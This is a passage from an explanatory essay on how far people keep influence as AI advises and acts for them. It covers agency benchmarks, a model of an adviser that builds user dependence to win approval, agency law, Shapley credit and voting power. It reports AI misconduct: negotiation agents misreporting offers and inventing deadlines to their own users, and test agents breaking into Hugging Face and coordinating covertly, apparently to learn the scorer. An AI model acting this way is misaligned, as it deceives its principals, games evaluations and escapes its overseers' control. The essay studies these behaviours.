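| Avoiding value manipulation | Weighs an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, against money | 42.1% | Meta 56.2%, Anthropic 25.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false claim in a paragraph | 39.6% | xAI 50.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the chatbot to make a major life decision | 39.2% | Anthropic 59.5%, xAI 17.8% |
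| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% | Claude 4.1 Opus 62.0%, GPT-5 42.9% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 Haiku 93.5%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.7% |

Newer models were much better at asking questions, but they didn't improve on every measure. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. The release of the Claude 4 models also coincided with the rise in disempowerment potential in Claude's user ratings. A chatbot that readily agrees to be someone's boyfriend could plausibly produce more of the conversations that worried Sharma and his colleagues. But the rise took several months, and many things besides the model changed in that time.

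The scores also depend on a debatable view of agency. An experienced user may know that her question is vague and prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question. Someone who wants an AI companion and gets a lecture on emotional dependence has had her choice overridden. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge both objections and discourage people from treating the scores as a ranking. They also had 468 people grade 900 of the answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, one person's grades agreed with the average of the others' at only 0.32. The AI grader's agreement with the human average was higher, at 0.58, but the people behind that average disagreed with one another about what supports agency.

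The newest models in the benchmark date from the summer of 2025. Claude's scores changed so much between two generations that these results are a poor guide to the systems people use in late 2026. Each test is also a single message, so the benchmark can't detect whether a user slowly stops deciding things for herself, even if the chatbot handles each request well.

### An adviser that benefits from being followed

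Oberman's model describes that slow change. In the model, the conversation itself changes ε, the fraction of decisions in which a person follows the advice. A safety check that treats ε as fixed at launch does not account for how the product later changes it.

In each round, the adviser either gives the most useful answer or sends a message that builds dependence, which Oberman calls cultivating. If reliance never fades, each cultivating message leads the user to follow the adviser on a fraction η of the decisions they were still making independently, as each consultation did in the earlier example.

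In Oberman's model, the adviser's reward is the user's approval. Cultivating reliance lowers approval by c straight away, because the message is slightly less useful. But people who rely on the adviser second-guess it less, so each round also brings extra approval of α × ε. Whether the gain outweighs the initial loss depends on how many rounds remain and how much the adviser values later ones.

In his worked example α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01, and the adviser values approval in the next round at 95% of approval now. By sending one cultivating message to a user who starts with no reliance, the adviser loses 0.1 and gains 0.01, discounted, in every later round. In a session of 15 rounds, the gains over the 14 later rounds total about 0.097, so the message is a net loss. If only the session length changes, to 16 rounds, the later gains total about 0.102, and the message is a net gain.

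If the relationship never ends, the adviser cultivates the user's reliance for 64 rounds, until the user follows it in about 47% of decisions. It then stops, because too little independence remains to be worth the effort of winning over. An adviser that values the next round at 99% of the current one continues until the user follows it in about 90% of decisions.

A limit on how far any single message can move a person doesn't prevent her reliance from growing. If she follows 5% of the advice, no message can change more than 5% of what she does, so every message passes a limit set at her current level of reliance. If she comes to follow 50%, the limit rises too, and every message still passes. Oberman finds that an outside cap on reliance limits how much of her guarantee she can lose, and that wiping the adviser's influence often enough removes its reason to cultivate her reliance. Neither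 measure undoes what the adviser has already steered her into, and both would also remove some useful help.

These results come from a mathematical model and depend on its invented numbers. If reliance faded by 5% a round, the same adviser would never benefit from cultivating it, even in an endless relationship. Oberman also assumes, rather than shows, that approval rises with reliance. The thumbs-up ratings for Claude are consistent with that assumption, but they compare different users' conversations and don't track one user as her reliance grows. The adviser doesn't have to plan to make people dependent, since a system that training has tuned for approval over long relationships could behave the same way.

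### Experiments on skills, values and habits

Oberman leaves out two other possible effects of long-term AI use. People may lose the skills they would need without AI, and they may start to want different things. Experimenters have begun to look for both effects.

In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 85 people worked on reading-comprehension problems with an AI assistant, while a control group of 83 worked without one. Everyone was then given the same three final problems without AI. The people who had used the assistant solved 76% of them, compared with 89% for the control group, and skipped more. Earlier experiments in the series found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning.

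The paper presents this as a general consequence of solving problems with AI, but the experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. Participants were tested in the same session in which they had help, so the results show people doing worse, and giving up more easily, just after losing an assistant. The effect may pass. A much longer experiment would be needed to find out whether a year of daily use leaves people permanently worse readers.

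The evidence on values is also short-term. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 people in four groups filled in a questionnaire about their value priorities before and after discussing dilemmas with chatbots from different companies. Their priorities shifted temporarily towards values that concern one's own life, such as achievement and pleasure, and away from those that concern other people. Sharma and his colleagues reserve the word "values" for principles that hold steady across situations, so they might say that the conversations changed what was on people's minds but not their values. A temporary shift can still matter if the person makes a decision while it lasts.

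*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) used logs of 140,000 sessions to study how 7,955 users settled into using chatbots. Users quickly formed ways of phrasing requests and then changed them little. How much they explored early on was strongly correlated with their later behaviour, including whether they kept using the chatbot. Zhu et al. call this an "agency paradox" because users can type anything into a chatbot and yet explore less. Phrasing habits are weak evidence of how far people follow a chatbot's advice, and people who explore early may differ in other ways. But if habits do form in the first few sessions, studies that recruit experienced users will miss the period when most of the change happens.

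There is also evidence of gains. Sturgeon and colleagues cite a 2024 *Science* paper by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which researchers had thought almost impossible to shift. Under the definition in *Who's in Charge?*, people whose beliefs become more accurate are less disempowered. In the worst Claude conversations, the same persuasive ability strengthened such beliefs.

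*Who's in Charge?* cites two randomised trials of sustained AI use from 2025, one led by Hannah Kirk and the other by Lennart Luettgau, neither of which found clear long-term benefits to psychological health or well-being. Luettgau's team did find that people readily follow personal advice from AI, which is the starting point of Oberman's model. Since influence is separate from welfare, the well-being results don't settle whether people gained influence.

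The balance between gains and losses partly reflects what researchers chose to measure. The conversation ratings could not record gains, and in the reading experiment researchers tested people only after taking the AI away. A person who keeps her assistant may read and write far more than she could before, and she would count as having lost something only if the assistant could be withdrawn or turned against her.

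### From one user to a population

Sharma and his colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would involve severe potential for distorted beliefs. This estimate counts conversations, and one person can have many. Suppose 10,000 people have 130 conversations each, and 1 conversation in 1,300 is severe, so 1,000 are severe. If these fall at random, about 950 people have at least one. If they all come from people who return to the same delusion twenty times, only 50 people are affected, but much more seriously. Researchers who look at each conversation in isolation can't tell these cases apart.

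The calculation also applies Claude's rate to every chatbot, although benchmark scores differ widely between companies and even between two generations from the same company. The seriousness of a loss of control also depends on what a person has lost control over. Chin and colleagues point out that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a man who lets a chatbot word his messages to his wife may still decide for himself whether to stay married.

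Even a reliable count of affected people wouldn't show the effect on a society, because it wouldn't measure whether those people were changing in the same direction. A thousand users who each come to believe in a different plot may harm themselves greatly but have little effect on an election. A slight, temporary shift towards personal focus in a million voters could decide an election if it came in the week of the vote, even if no rater would mark any of their conversations as severe. Oberman limits his own result in a similar way, calling his guarantee "per-relationship, not systemic". An institution might cap how far people come to rely on an adviser, but the officials setting the cap would probably ask the adviser for help with it.

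## When an AI acts for someone, whose influence is it?

An AI delegate is an AI system that decides or acts on behalf of someone, called its principal in law and economics. Unlike an adviser, whom a person can ignore, a delegate sends the message or signs the agreement itself. Suppose the baker in the hypothetical town tells a delegate to get planning permission for a bigger shop. It bargains overnight with the council's planning system, and by morning she has permission for a rear extension, on condition that she closes at noon on Sundays.

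She asked for a bigger shop and will get one, so some of the result is clearly hers. But the delegate's developer trained it to bargain in a certain way, and the Sunday condition may not reflect anything she or anyone else wanted. We could judge how much credit she deserves by asking whether she authorised the deal, whether the delegate responded to her reasons, or whether the deal would have been different if she had wanted something else, but these questions don't always lead to the same answer.

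### What the principal authorised

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Noam Kolt draws on the common law of agency, the judge-made rules for people who act for others, as a lawyer does for a client. US courts often rely on a summary of these rules, the Restatement (Third) of Agency.

An agent has actual authority for an act if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she consents to it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that this authority extends to acts the principal never specified. The baker's delegate may therefore fill in the forms and pay the usual fee. It is harder to say whether the delegate may give up her Sunday afternoons. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells a delegate to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say which website to use, which customers to target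 or how to reach them. A human agent is legally expected to fill such gaps by reasonably working out what the principal wants, and sometimes to go back and ask.

Actual authority is good evidence of influence when instructions are precise. If the baker asks for a rear extension and nothing else, the extension follows from her choice. The vaguer the instruction, the more of the outcome depends on the delegate's own choices, although the law may still treat all of it as the baker's doing.

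Apparent authority depends on what outsiders have reason to believe. Suppose the baker told the council last year that the delegate handles all her planning business, and then privately told the delegate never to bargain over opening hours. If the delegate were human and promised the Sunday closing anyway, the promise would probably bind her even though she had forbidden it, because the council relied on what she had told it.

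A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If she knows the relevant facts and accepts a deal that her agent had no authority to make, the deal has the same legal effect as if she had authorised it from the start. She may have had no part in shaping the deal, but if she could have refused it without losing much, she had a veto, which is a form of influence. It is less influence than choosing the terms, because she could only accept or reject the deal.

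Apparent authority and ratification determine who must honour a deal, regardless of who shaped it. This works well in law, because people who deal with an agent need to know whether they can rely on him, but it makes both doctrines poor measures of influence.

Whether agency law applies to AI systems is also unsettled. The Restatement treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", at least for the present. On that view the delegate is a tool, and everything it does, including the Sunday promise, counts as the baker's act. If courts treated the delegate as an agent, the baker would answer only for acts within its actual or apparent authority and those she ratified. Kolt reports that legal scholars disagree, and that one proposed compromise is to apply agency law more readily as systems become more autonomous. He uses agency law only to analyse the problem. *Towards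 Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, adds that the literature relies heavily on common law and leaves out civil, religious and customary legal systems. The baker's legal position could therefore change if she moved her shop to another country, even if her effect on the outcome stayed the same.

### Whose reasons the delegate follows

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, thinking mainly of autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and effects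 and recognises her own moral responsibility for them.

Suppose the baker wants a bigger shop because her daughter is joining the business, and Sunday afternoons bring in a fifth of her income. A delegate that tracked her reasons would have refused the Sunday condition or asked her about it, because a larger shop that earns less doesn't help her daughter. Testing for tracking can therefore detect failures that testing for authorisation can miss, since a delegate may follow its instructions and still defeat their purpose.

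The tracing condition is harder to satisfy. The baker knows what the deal means for her shop but not how the delegate bargains, and the developer's engineers, who know something about how it bargains, have never heard of her shop. Kolt points out that delegates may also pass work on to other delegates, which adds steps between the person and the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people will be able to oversee AI labour closely, because it may be too fast, large and complex to follow. If they are right, more outcomes will fail the tracing condition as delegation spreads, even if every delegate works well.

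The tracking test can show that human reasons guide a delegate, but not whose reasons they are, because it counts the reasons of designers as well as users. This limits its use as a measure of one person's influence. A shopping assistant that steers people towards the developer's business partners can do very well on the test by responding to the developer's reasons. Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets goals from the system it uses to achieve them, and this distinction allows two entities to use the same system. A delegate can serve its user on one question and its developer on another, or serve an institution without serving the people who run it.

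Tracing has a different limitation. It concerns responsibility for an outcome, which is different from getting the outcome one wanted. A developer can be responsible for harm it neither wanted nor foresaw.

### Whether the outcome would have changed

Under the counterfactual test, the principal gets credit for an outcome only if wanting something else would have changed it. If the baker would have got a rear extension even after asking for an upper storey, her preference did not influence the outcome, whatever she had authorised.

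An investigator can change one line of an AI delegate's instructions and run it again to see what difference the line made, as she could with a computerised application form. She can't rerun a lawyer's meeting in this way.

Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* describes a test of how AI models choose products for a shopper. The writer searched the catalogue of Shopify, a company that runs online shops, for "coffee beans" and saved the top 20 results. He then gave the list to three Claude models and asked each one 50 times to choose one product. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 tended to choose the dark roast with the most reviews. Opus 5 chose a medium roast 48 times out of 50, and its stated reason was that this was the safest choice for someone who hadn't stated a preference.

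The shopper had said nothing about taste, so the differences came from the models. The test doesn't show how often a model overrides a stated taste, and a real shopping service would add its own instructions. An investigator has to run each version many times, because a delegate that picks the medium roast 48 times out of 50 will sometimes pick something else even when nothing has changed. A single different result therefore proves little.

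Rerunning the delegate also doesn't show how the rest of the world would have responded. A copy of the baker's delegate could bargain with a copy of the council's system, but not with the neighbours who might have objected to an upper storey.

### One thousand purchases

Counting changed outcomes leads to a puzzle when the user and the developer both affect the same decision. Suppose an assistant makes one purchase for each of 1,000 users, choosing between two products each time. The user prefers one of the products, and the developer has set a default that favours one of them.

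An investigator reruns the purchases with every user's preference reversed, and 600 change. She restores the preferences and reverses the developer's default, and 500 change. Of these purchases, 100 change in both reruns. For example, the assistant might buy an expensive coffee only if the user likes it and the default favours it, and otherwise buy a cheap one. If both conditions hold, reversing either one changes the purchase.

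| Purchases | Does reversing the user's preference change them? | Does reversing the default change them? | Shapley credit to users | Shapley credit to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Yes | No | 500 | 0 |
| 400 | No | Yes | 0 | 400 |
| 100 | Yes | Yes | 50 | 50 |
| Total: 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 550 | 450 |

On the counterfactual test, users get credit for 600 purchases and the developer for 500, which adds up to 1,100 although there were only 1,000. Both figures are correct, because some purchases depended on both the users and the developer. Similarly, if a safe needs two keys, either keyholder can keep it shut, so it would be misleading to say that each has only half an influence over it. The overlap is a problem only when someone wants to state shares of influence, because 60% for users and 50% for the developer add up to more than 100%.

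The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is a standard way to divide such a total. The calculation reverses the users' preference and the developer's default one after the other, in both orders. Each party's share is the average number of additional purchases that its reversal changes. If the users' preference is reversed first, 600 purchases change, and reversing the developer's default then changes the remaining 400. If the default is reversed first, 500 purchases change, and reversing the preference then changes the remaining 500.

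Users: (600 + 500) / 2 = 550

Developer: (400 + 500) / 2 = 450

The credits now add up to 1,000, because each party gets half of the 100 shared purchases. Shapley proved that this is the only way to divide credit that meets four conditions. It gives out exactly the total, gives equal credit to parties that contribute identically, gives nothing to a party that never changes the total, and produces the same result whether one divides all the purchases at once or divides them separately and adds the results.

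The result also depends on assumptions beyond these conditions, such as that reversing the preference and the default together changes all 1,000 purchases. If the 100 shared purchases instead went back to the original product, the joint total would be 900, with 500 credited to the users and 400 to the developer. Neither would get credit for the shared purchases, although either could change them alone.

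A share of influence also depends on whom the investigator counts. Suppose a seller could have changed the same 100 purchases, and no others, by improving its listing. Counting the seller splits the credit for those purchases three ways, so the users' total falls from 550 to about 533, even though users can change just as many purchases as before.

The size of the reversals is also a choice. A user can easily come to prefer the other coffee, but a developer that depends on a partner's payments may be unable to reverse its default. If the developer can only adjust the default slightly, 500 overstates its influence. If it could do much more than reverse the default, such as refusing to sell some products altogether, 500 may understate its influence.

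The Shapley division gives shares that add up to the total, but the counterfactual totals show more clearly what each party can do. The developer can change 500 purchases with one decision, while no user can change more than one. The Shapley division credits the developer with 450 purchases and the average user with 0.55, a ratio of about 818 to 1. Both methods show that the developer has far more influence than the average user, but the choice between them affects any figure for how concentrated influence is.

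Every user could still look well served. Suppose the 400 people whose purchases depend only on the default happen to like what it favours. All 1,000 users then get the product they prefer, and a satisfaction survey would show no problem. Those 400 people are lucky in Dowding's sense, because they would have received the same product if their tastes had been the opposite. None of them could discover this from her own purchase. Only a comparison across many users would reveal the developer's influence.

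Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect firms to compete to design, deploy and make money from agents, which would give some of them a reason to set defaults in their own favour. But the default may also be nobody's deliberate choice. A preference for medium roast could easily emerge from training without anyone at the company intending it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into outcomes that nobody wants. A developer that could find and reverse such a quirk still has influence over the purchases, because they depend on whether it does so. If it could neither predict nor correct the quirk, counting those 500 purchases as its influence would be a mistake.

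The users' 600 may also be too high because the test takes each user's preference as given, even if the assistant's recommendation of the product last year created it. Crediting the developer for that preference would require rerunning the year with a different default, which isn't possible because an investigator can copy the assistant but not the user.

### How well delegates represent people

The figures for the 1,000 purchases are invented, but researchers have begun to measure how closely real delegates follow the people they act for. Some of the best evidence comes from a small market described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude interview 69 of its employees about belongings they wanted to sell and things they might buy. Each person received $100 and a Claude delegate, which then traded with the other delegates without consulting anyone. The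 delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants were broadly satisfied.

One AI delegate bought the person it represented a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found the delegate's model of his taste uncanny, but the delegate knew only roughly what he liked and didn't know what he owned. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and nobody could correct a delegate once trading began.

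Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured this gap more directly. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, talked briefly to Claude about their reading, and sent a delegate to trade for them. They also ranked ten books. The delegate's ranking agreed with the employee's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing, which Anthropic considered surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. The delegates traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

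To serve someone well, an AI has to know what she wants, and her instructions also have to affect the result. In Project Deal, some participants asked their delegates to haggle hard and others asked them to be nice. Sellers who asked for hard haggling got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given in the interview, about $26 higher on average. After accounting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions on the chance of a sale or on the price. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay less either. The delegates did follow instructions about style, and one bargained throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its principal's request. People seem to have influenced prices through the amounts they asked for, and their instructions about how to bargain made hardly any difference.

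Other evidence points the other way. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), the economists Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that bargained on their behalf, and compared the results with those of people bargaining directly. The agents' results varied more, and the characteristics of the person who had written the instructions helped predict them. This suggests that some people get more of what they want from an agent because they write better instructions. Project Deal may have differed because its participants answered an interview and Claude turned their answers into instructions, which may have evened out differences in skill. It also had only 69 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

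The choice of model mattered in Project Deal. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus made about two more deals on average. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. The same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bicycle for $65 when represented by Opus and $38 when represented by Haiku.

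The seller's wishes were the same both times, so they can't explain the extra $27. In an experiment with random assignment, it seems right to credit the extra to whoever assigned the models. But people ordinarily count a good lawyer's success as the client's, and a seller who chose and paid for a better model could likewise claim the extra as hers. A stronger delegate increases what its principal can achieve, her power-to, even if it understands her no better than a weaker one would. Some of her gain comes at the other side's expense, as with the bicycle.

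Participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading small items with colleagues, so people selling a house may not be as easygoing. But anyone who sees only her own deal, including someone selling a house, has nothing to compare it with.

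More involvement might help a principal steer her delegate and notice its mistakes. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in 11,200 simulated negotiations across seven games and eight models. In the baseline, each agent received a written description of its user's preferences and bargained alone. In the comparison, one side's agent could consult its user, played by a language model, who had to approve the final deal.

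The side with an active user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain disappeared when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", and it was 7.0% when the user spoke up at the start and then went passive. Users therefore gained from giving substantive input, not from supervision alone. The gain was largest in games where the parties haggled over a single price or sum of money, and absent in the two games where they divided several kinds of items that each party valued differently.

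However, agents behaved worse when a user was involved. In 14.3% of games with a user, agents behaved badly towards the person they represented. They reported an offer as higher than it was, claimed to have sent a counteroffer when they hadn't, or invented deadlines to press her into agreeing. Bad behaviour towards the other side roughly doubled. Some increase in bad behaviour towards users was inevitable, because an agent can't mislead a user who isn't there. But these behaviours also appeared with users who sent only stock replies, and they were unrelated to payouts, so an investigator who looked only at results would have missed them.

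These findings weaken the case for relying on a principal's approval. In the law of agency, ratification requires that the principal know the relevant facts. If she relies on the delegate for those facts, and it tells her that the other side has offered $52 when the real offer is $48, her approval is poor evidence that the deal reflects what she wanted. Kolt similarly warns that human agents' duty to tell their principals what they know is hard to apply to AI systems, because researchers can't reliably establish what a system "knows". The users in these negotiations were simulated, though, and real people might check more or less carefully. Another language model also judged the agents' conduct.

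Carrying out a person's instructions faithfully can also have drawbacks. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Nils Köbis and his colleagues paid people according to the number they reported for a die roll, so they had a reason to lie. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they could have a machine report for them and set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% asked for full honesty. People who would not lie themselves were apparently willing to set a goal that required lying. In a version with written instructions, language models were far more likely than human helpers to carry out instructions to cheat completely.

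The human helpers who refused limited what their principals could do, so replacing them with machines that complied gave the principals more influence over the report. The principals' responsibility is less clear on a strict authorisation test, because they never told the machine to lie, but on the counterfactual test the lie follows from the goal they chose. A test that looked only for explicit instructions would let them benefit from the lie without being held responsible for it.

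### When no principal gets the credit

Sometimes a delegate does something that no one wanted, and the tests can then fail to identify a principal. In a mild case from Project Deal, an employee called Mikaela told her delegate that it could buy one thing under $5 as a gift to itself, and it paid $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. She authorised the purchase, and her wish that the delegate choose for itself explains why it bought anything at all. But she had no preference that could have changed which item it chose, and presumably nobody at Anthropic trained Claude to want ping-pong balls. Her influence therefore covers the decision to spend up to $5, but the choice of item can't be attributed to anyone.

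In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for skill in cyberattacks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published reports on the attack in August. METR found that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, and that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

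The agents had no actual authority, because a test assignment can't reasonably be read as permission to attack an outside company. Apparent authority is irrelevant, because Hugging Face wasn't relying on any promise by OpenAI. OpenAI didn't ratify the attack either, since it acted to contain the agents when it discovered what they had done. The tracking condition also fails, because the attack served no reason that OpenAI had. Tracing does lead back to people at OpenAI, who built the agents and ran the test.

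Under the counterfactual test, OpenAI had influence over whether the attack took place, because cancelling the exercise or isolating the agents properly would have prevented it. But once the agents had left the exercise, and until someone noticed, what they did no longer varied with what anyone at OpenAI wanted. Someone who leaves a gate open could have prevented the dog's escape and is responsible for it, but she doesn't choose which gardens it digs up. OpenAI was likewise responsible for losing control of the agents, but that doesn't make the attack an exercise of its influence.

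Human agents who exceed their authority risk being sued or losing their pay or job. Kolt doubts that such risks will deter AI agents, because rewards and penalties may not change how they pursue their goals, and monitoring may fail when they act very quickly or in unexpected ways. Principals may therefore have to keep AI agents within their authority through the design of the system and the permissions they give it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, in which case they would have no principal whose authority they could exceed.

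Outcomes without a principal can distort measurements that divide up credit for influence. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 purchases would stay the same even if users reversed their preferences, the developer reversed its default, or both. The Shapley credits would then add up to 800. An investigator who reported credits as percentages of those 800 purchases would attribute all the influence to humans and leave out the other 200. Some of the 200 may have an ordinary explanation, such as a shop that stocks only one brand of coffee. An AI system decided the rest, and no human could have changed them.

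## How do individual influences add up to a group's?

Adding up the credit due to each member would not measure a group's influence, even if an investigator could credit every outcome to the right person. Voting shows this most clearly, because a voting rule defines exactly how individual choices produce a result, so anyone can work out who could have changed it.

### The chance of being pivotal

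A voter is pivotal if changing her vote would change the result. In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, measured a voter's power by how often she would be pivotal if everyone voted by tossing a coin. Few political scientists noticed. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf independently reached much the same idea, and the measure is now named after both men.

It would be simpler to count how often a voter ends up on the winning side, but Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, show why that misleads. From 1958 to 1972 Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union. Given the other countries' votes and the number needed to pass a proposal, Luxembourg's vote could never change a result. Yet it would have been on the winning side in 32 of the 64 possible vote patterns. Penrose's formula removes this luck. If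 r is the chance that a voter is on the winning side when everyone votes at random, her power is:

ψ = 2r − 1

A member's power is twice the share of voting patterns in which it is on the winning side, minus 1. This is 0 for Luxembourg and 1 for a dictator, and it always equals the member's chance of being pivotal. Belgium was on the winning side in 38 of the 64 patterns, so its power was 2 × 38/64 − 1, or about 0.19.

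### A committee of five

Suppose five people vote yes or no on a proposal. Under majority rule, a member is pivotal when the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of their 16 possible voting patterns, so her power is 0.375. Under unanimity, she is pivotal only if all four others vote yes, which happens in 1 of the 16. If one member is a dictator, she is always pivotal and the others never are.

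The sociologist James Coleman measured a group's ability to act, which he called the "power of a collectivity to act", as the share of all possible vote patterns that pass a proposal.

| Rule | Each member's power | Sum | Committee's power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.375 | 1.875 | 16/32 = 0.5 |
| Unanimity | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 1/32 ≈ 0.03 |
| Dictator | 1 for one member, 0 for the others | 1 | 16/32 = 0.5 |

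The sum can exceed 1 because credit overlaps, as it did with the 1,000 purchases. When a proposal passes by three to two, any one of the three who voted for it could have stopped it. The sum is the average number of pivotal members per vote, and we can learn little from it about the committee as a body. The committee has the same power to act under majority rule as under a dictator, but the sum is 1.875 under majority rule and 1 under a dictator.

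Felsenthal and Machover use a bet to express these numbers in money. Someone will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and she knows nothing about how the members will vote. She should pay up to £375,000 for one member's vote under majority rule, but only up to £62,500 under unanimity, because the proposal will almost certainly fail even with that vote.

Coleman's *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968, an early version of a chapter published in 1971) found that the rules of the United Nations Security Council had nearly immobilised it from the start, and that enlarging it made this worse. If members could only vote yes or no, 57 of the original 11-member council's 2,048 possible vote patterns would pass a proposal, or 2.8%. With 15 members, 848 of 32,768 would, or 2.6%. In practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking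 a proposal, so the true figures are somewhat higher.

### Is there a fixed amount of power?

If the committee switches from unanimity to majority rule, every member's power rises sixfold. This would be impossible if power were zero-sum, meaning that one person could gain it only at someone else's expense.

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons argued that power is not zero-sum. According to the encyclopedia entry *collective and distributive power*, he distinguished in 1960 between distributive power, which A has over B, and collective power, which A and B can increase by cooperating. In "On the Concept of Political Power" (1963), he compared power to money. Banks can increase the amount of money by lending, and he thought leaders could increase the amount of power in a society if people trusted them to pursue shared goals.

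The committee example supports his claim about the total, but individual members' power can't be added up like money. In the 1958 Council of Ministers, France and Germany each had a power of 0.3125 and Belgium had 0.1875, for a sum of 0.8125. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that if the three had agreed always to vote together, their bloc would have had a power of 0.75. In the committee under unanimity, the sum is too low instead. Three members with 0.0625 each add up to 0.1875, but as a bloc they would have 0.25.

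Critics of Parsons thought he had neglected conflict. *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968) argues that his view was at least as partisan as the one he wanted to replace, because he dismissed much of what was in dispute as unimportant. Read's *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-Sum?* (2011) calls for a better theory in which the total amount of power can vary, but describes Parsons's version as "insightful but flawed".

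The switch to majority rule shows why the critics have a point. Coleman distinguished the power to initiate action from the power to prevent it. Under unanimity, any member can stop a proposal. Under majority rule, changing her vote to no would stop it in only 6 of the 16 vote patterns in which she votes yes. A member who mainly wants things to stay as they are therefore loses from the switch, even though her Penrose power rises.

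The zero-sum view may appeal to people partly because some measures divide a fixed total by design. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley, whose method divided the credit for the 1,000 purchases, and the economist Martin Shubik applied the same method to voting. Their index always adds up to 1, and it gives each member of the committee 0.2 under both majority rule and unanimity. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, argue that this index measures a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves, while Penrose measured influence over the result. They blame decades of confusion on researchers who treated influence as a prize to be shared. Dividing Penrose's figures by their sum, as the relative version of Banzhaf's index does, has the same drawback, since it also gives everyone 0.2 under both rules.

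### Giving seats to AI systems

Suppose the committee decides by majority rule and AI systems take over its seats one at a time, with no human deciding how they vote. A person who could tell an AI how to vote would in effect hold its seat.

| Human seats | Sum of human powers, AIs vote independently | Sum of human powers, AIs vote alike | Human bloc, AIs vote independently | Human bloc, AIs vote alike |
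|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.875 | 1.875 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |

If everyone votes independently, the sum of the human members' powers falls by 0.375 with each seat they lose, starting with the first. But if the humans vote as a bloc, they still decide every vote as long as they hold at least three of the five seats.

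With two seats, the human bloc's power depends on whether the three AIs vote independently. If they do, the bloc decides the outcome unless all three AIs vote the same way, which happens in 2 of their 8 voting patterns, so its power is 0.75. If the AIs are copies that always vote alike, they always have a majority, and the bloc's power is 0. If the copies vote as one in a fraction q of decisions and independently in the rest, the bloc's power is 0.75 × (1 − q), which is 0.075 at q = 0.9.

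Copies can weaken people even when people hold most of the seats. If three humans and two AIs all vote independently, each human's power is 0.375. If the two AIs always vote alike, each human's power drops to 0.25, while the pair of AIs has 0.75. Copies of the same model are unlikely to vote independently, judging by how consistently Claude Opus 5 chose the same coffee.

The human bloc's figure measures what people could do if they agreed, and the sum measures how often individual people matter when they don't. Five people may manage to act together, but that doesn't tell us whether humanity could. The table shows how much can depend on acting together. With three seats, people who do can decide everything, while people who don't may already have less power than the machines.

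### What random voting leaves out

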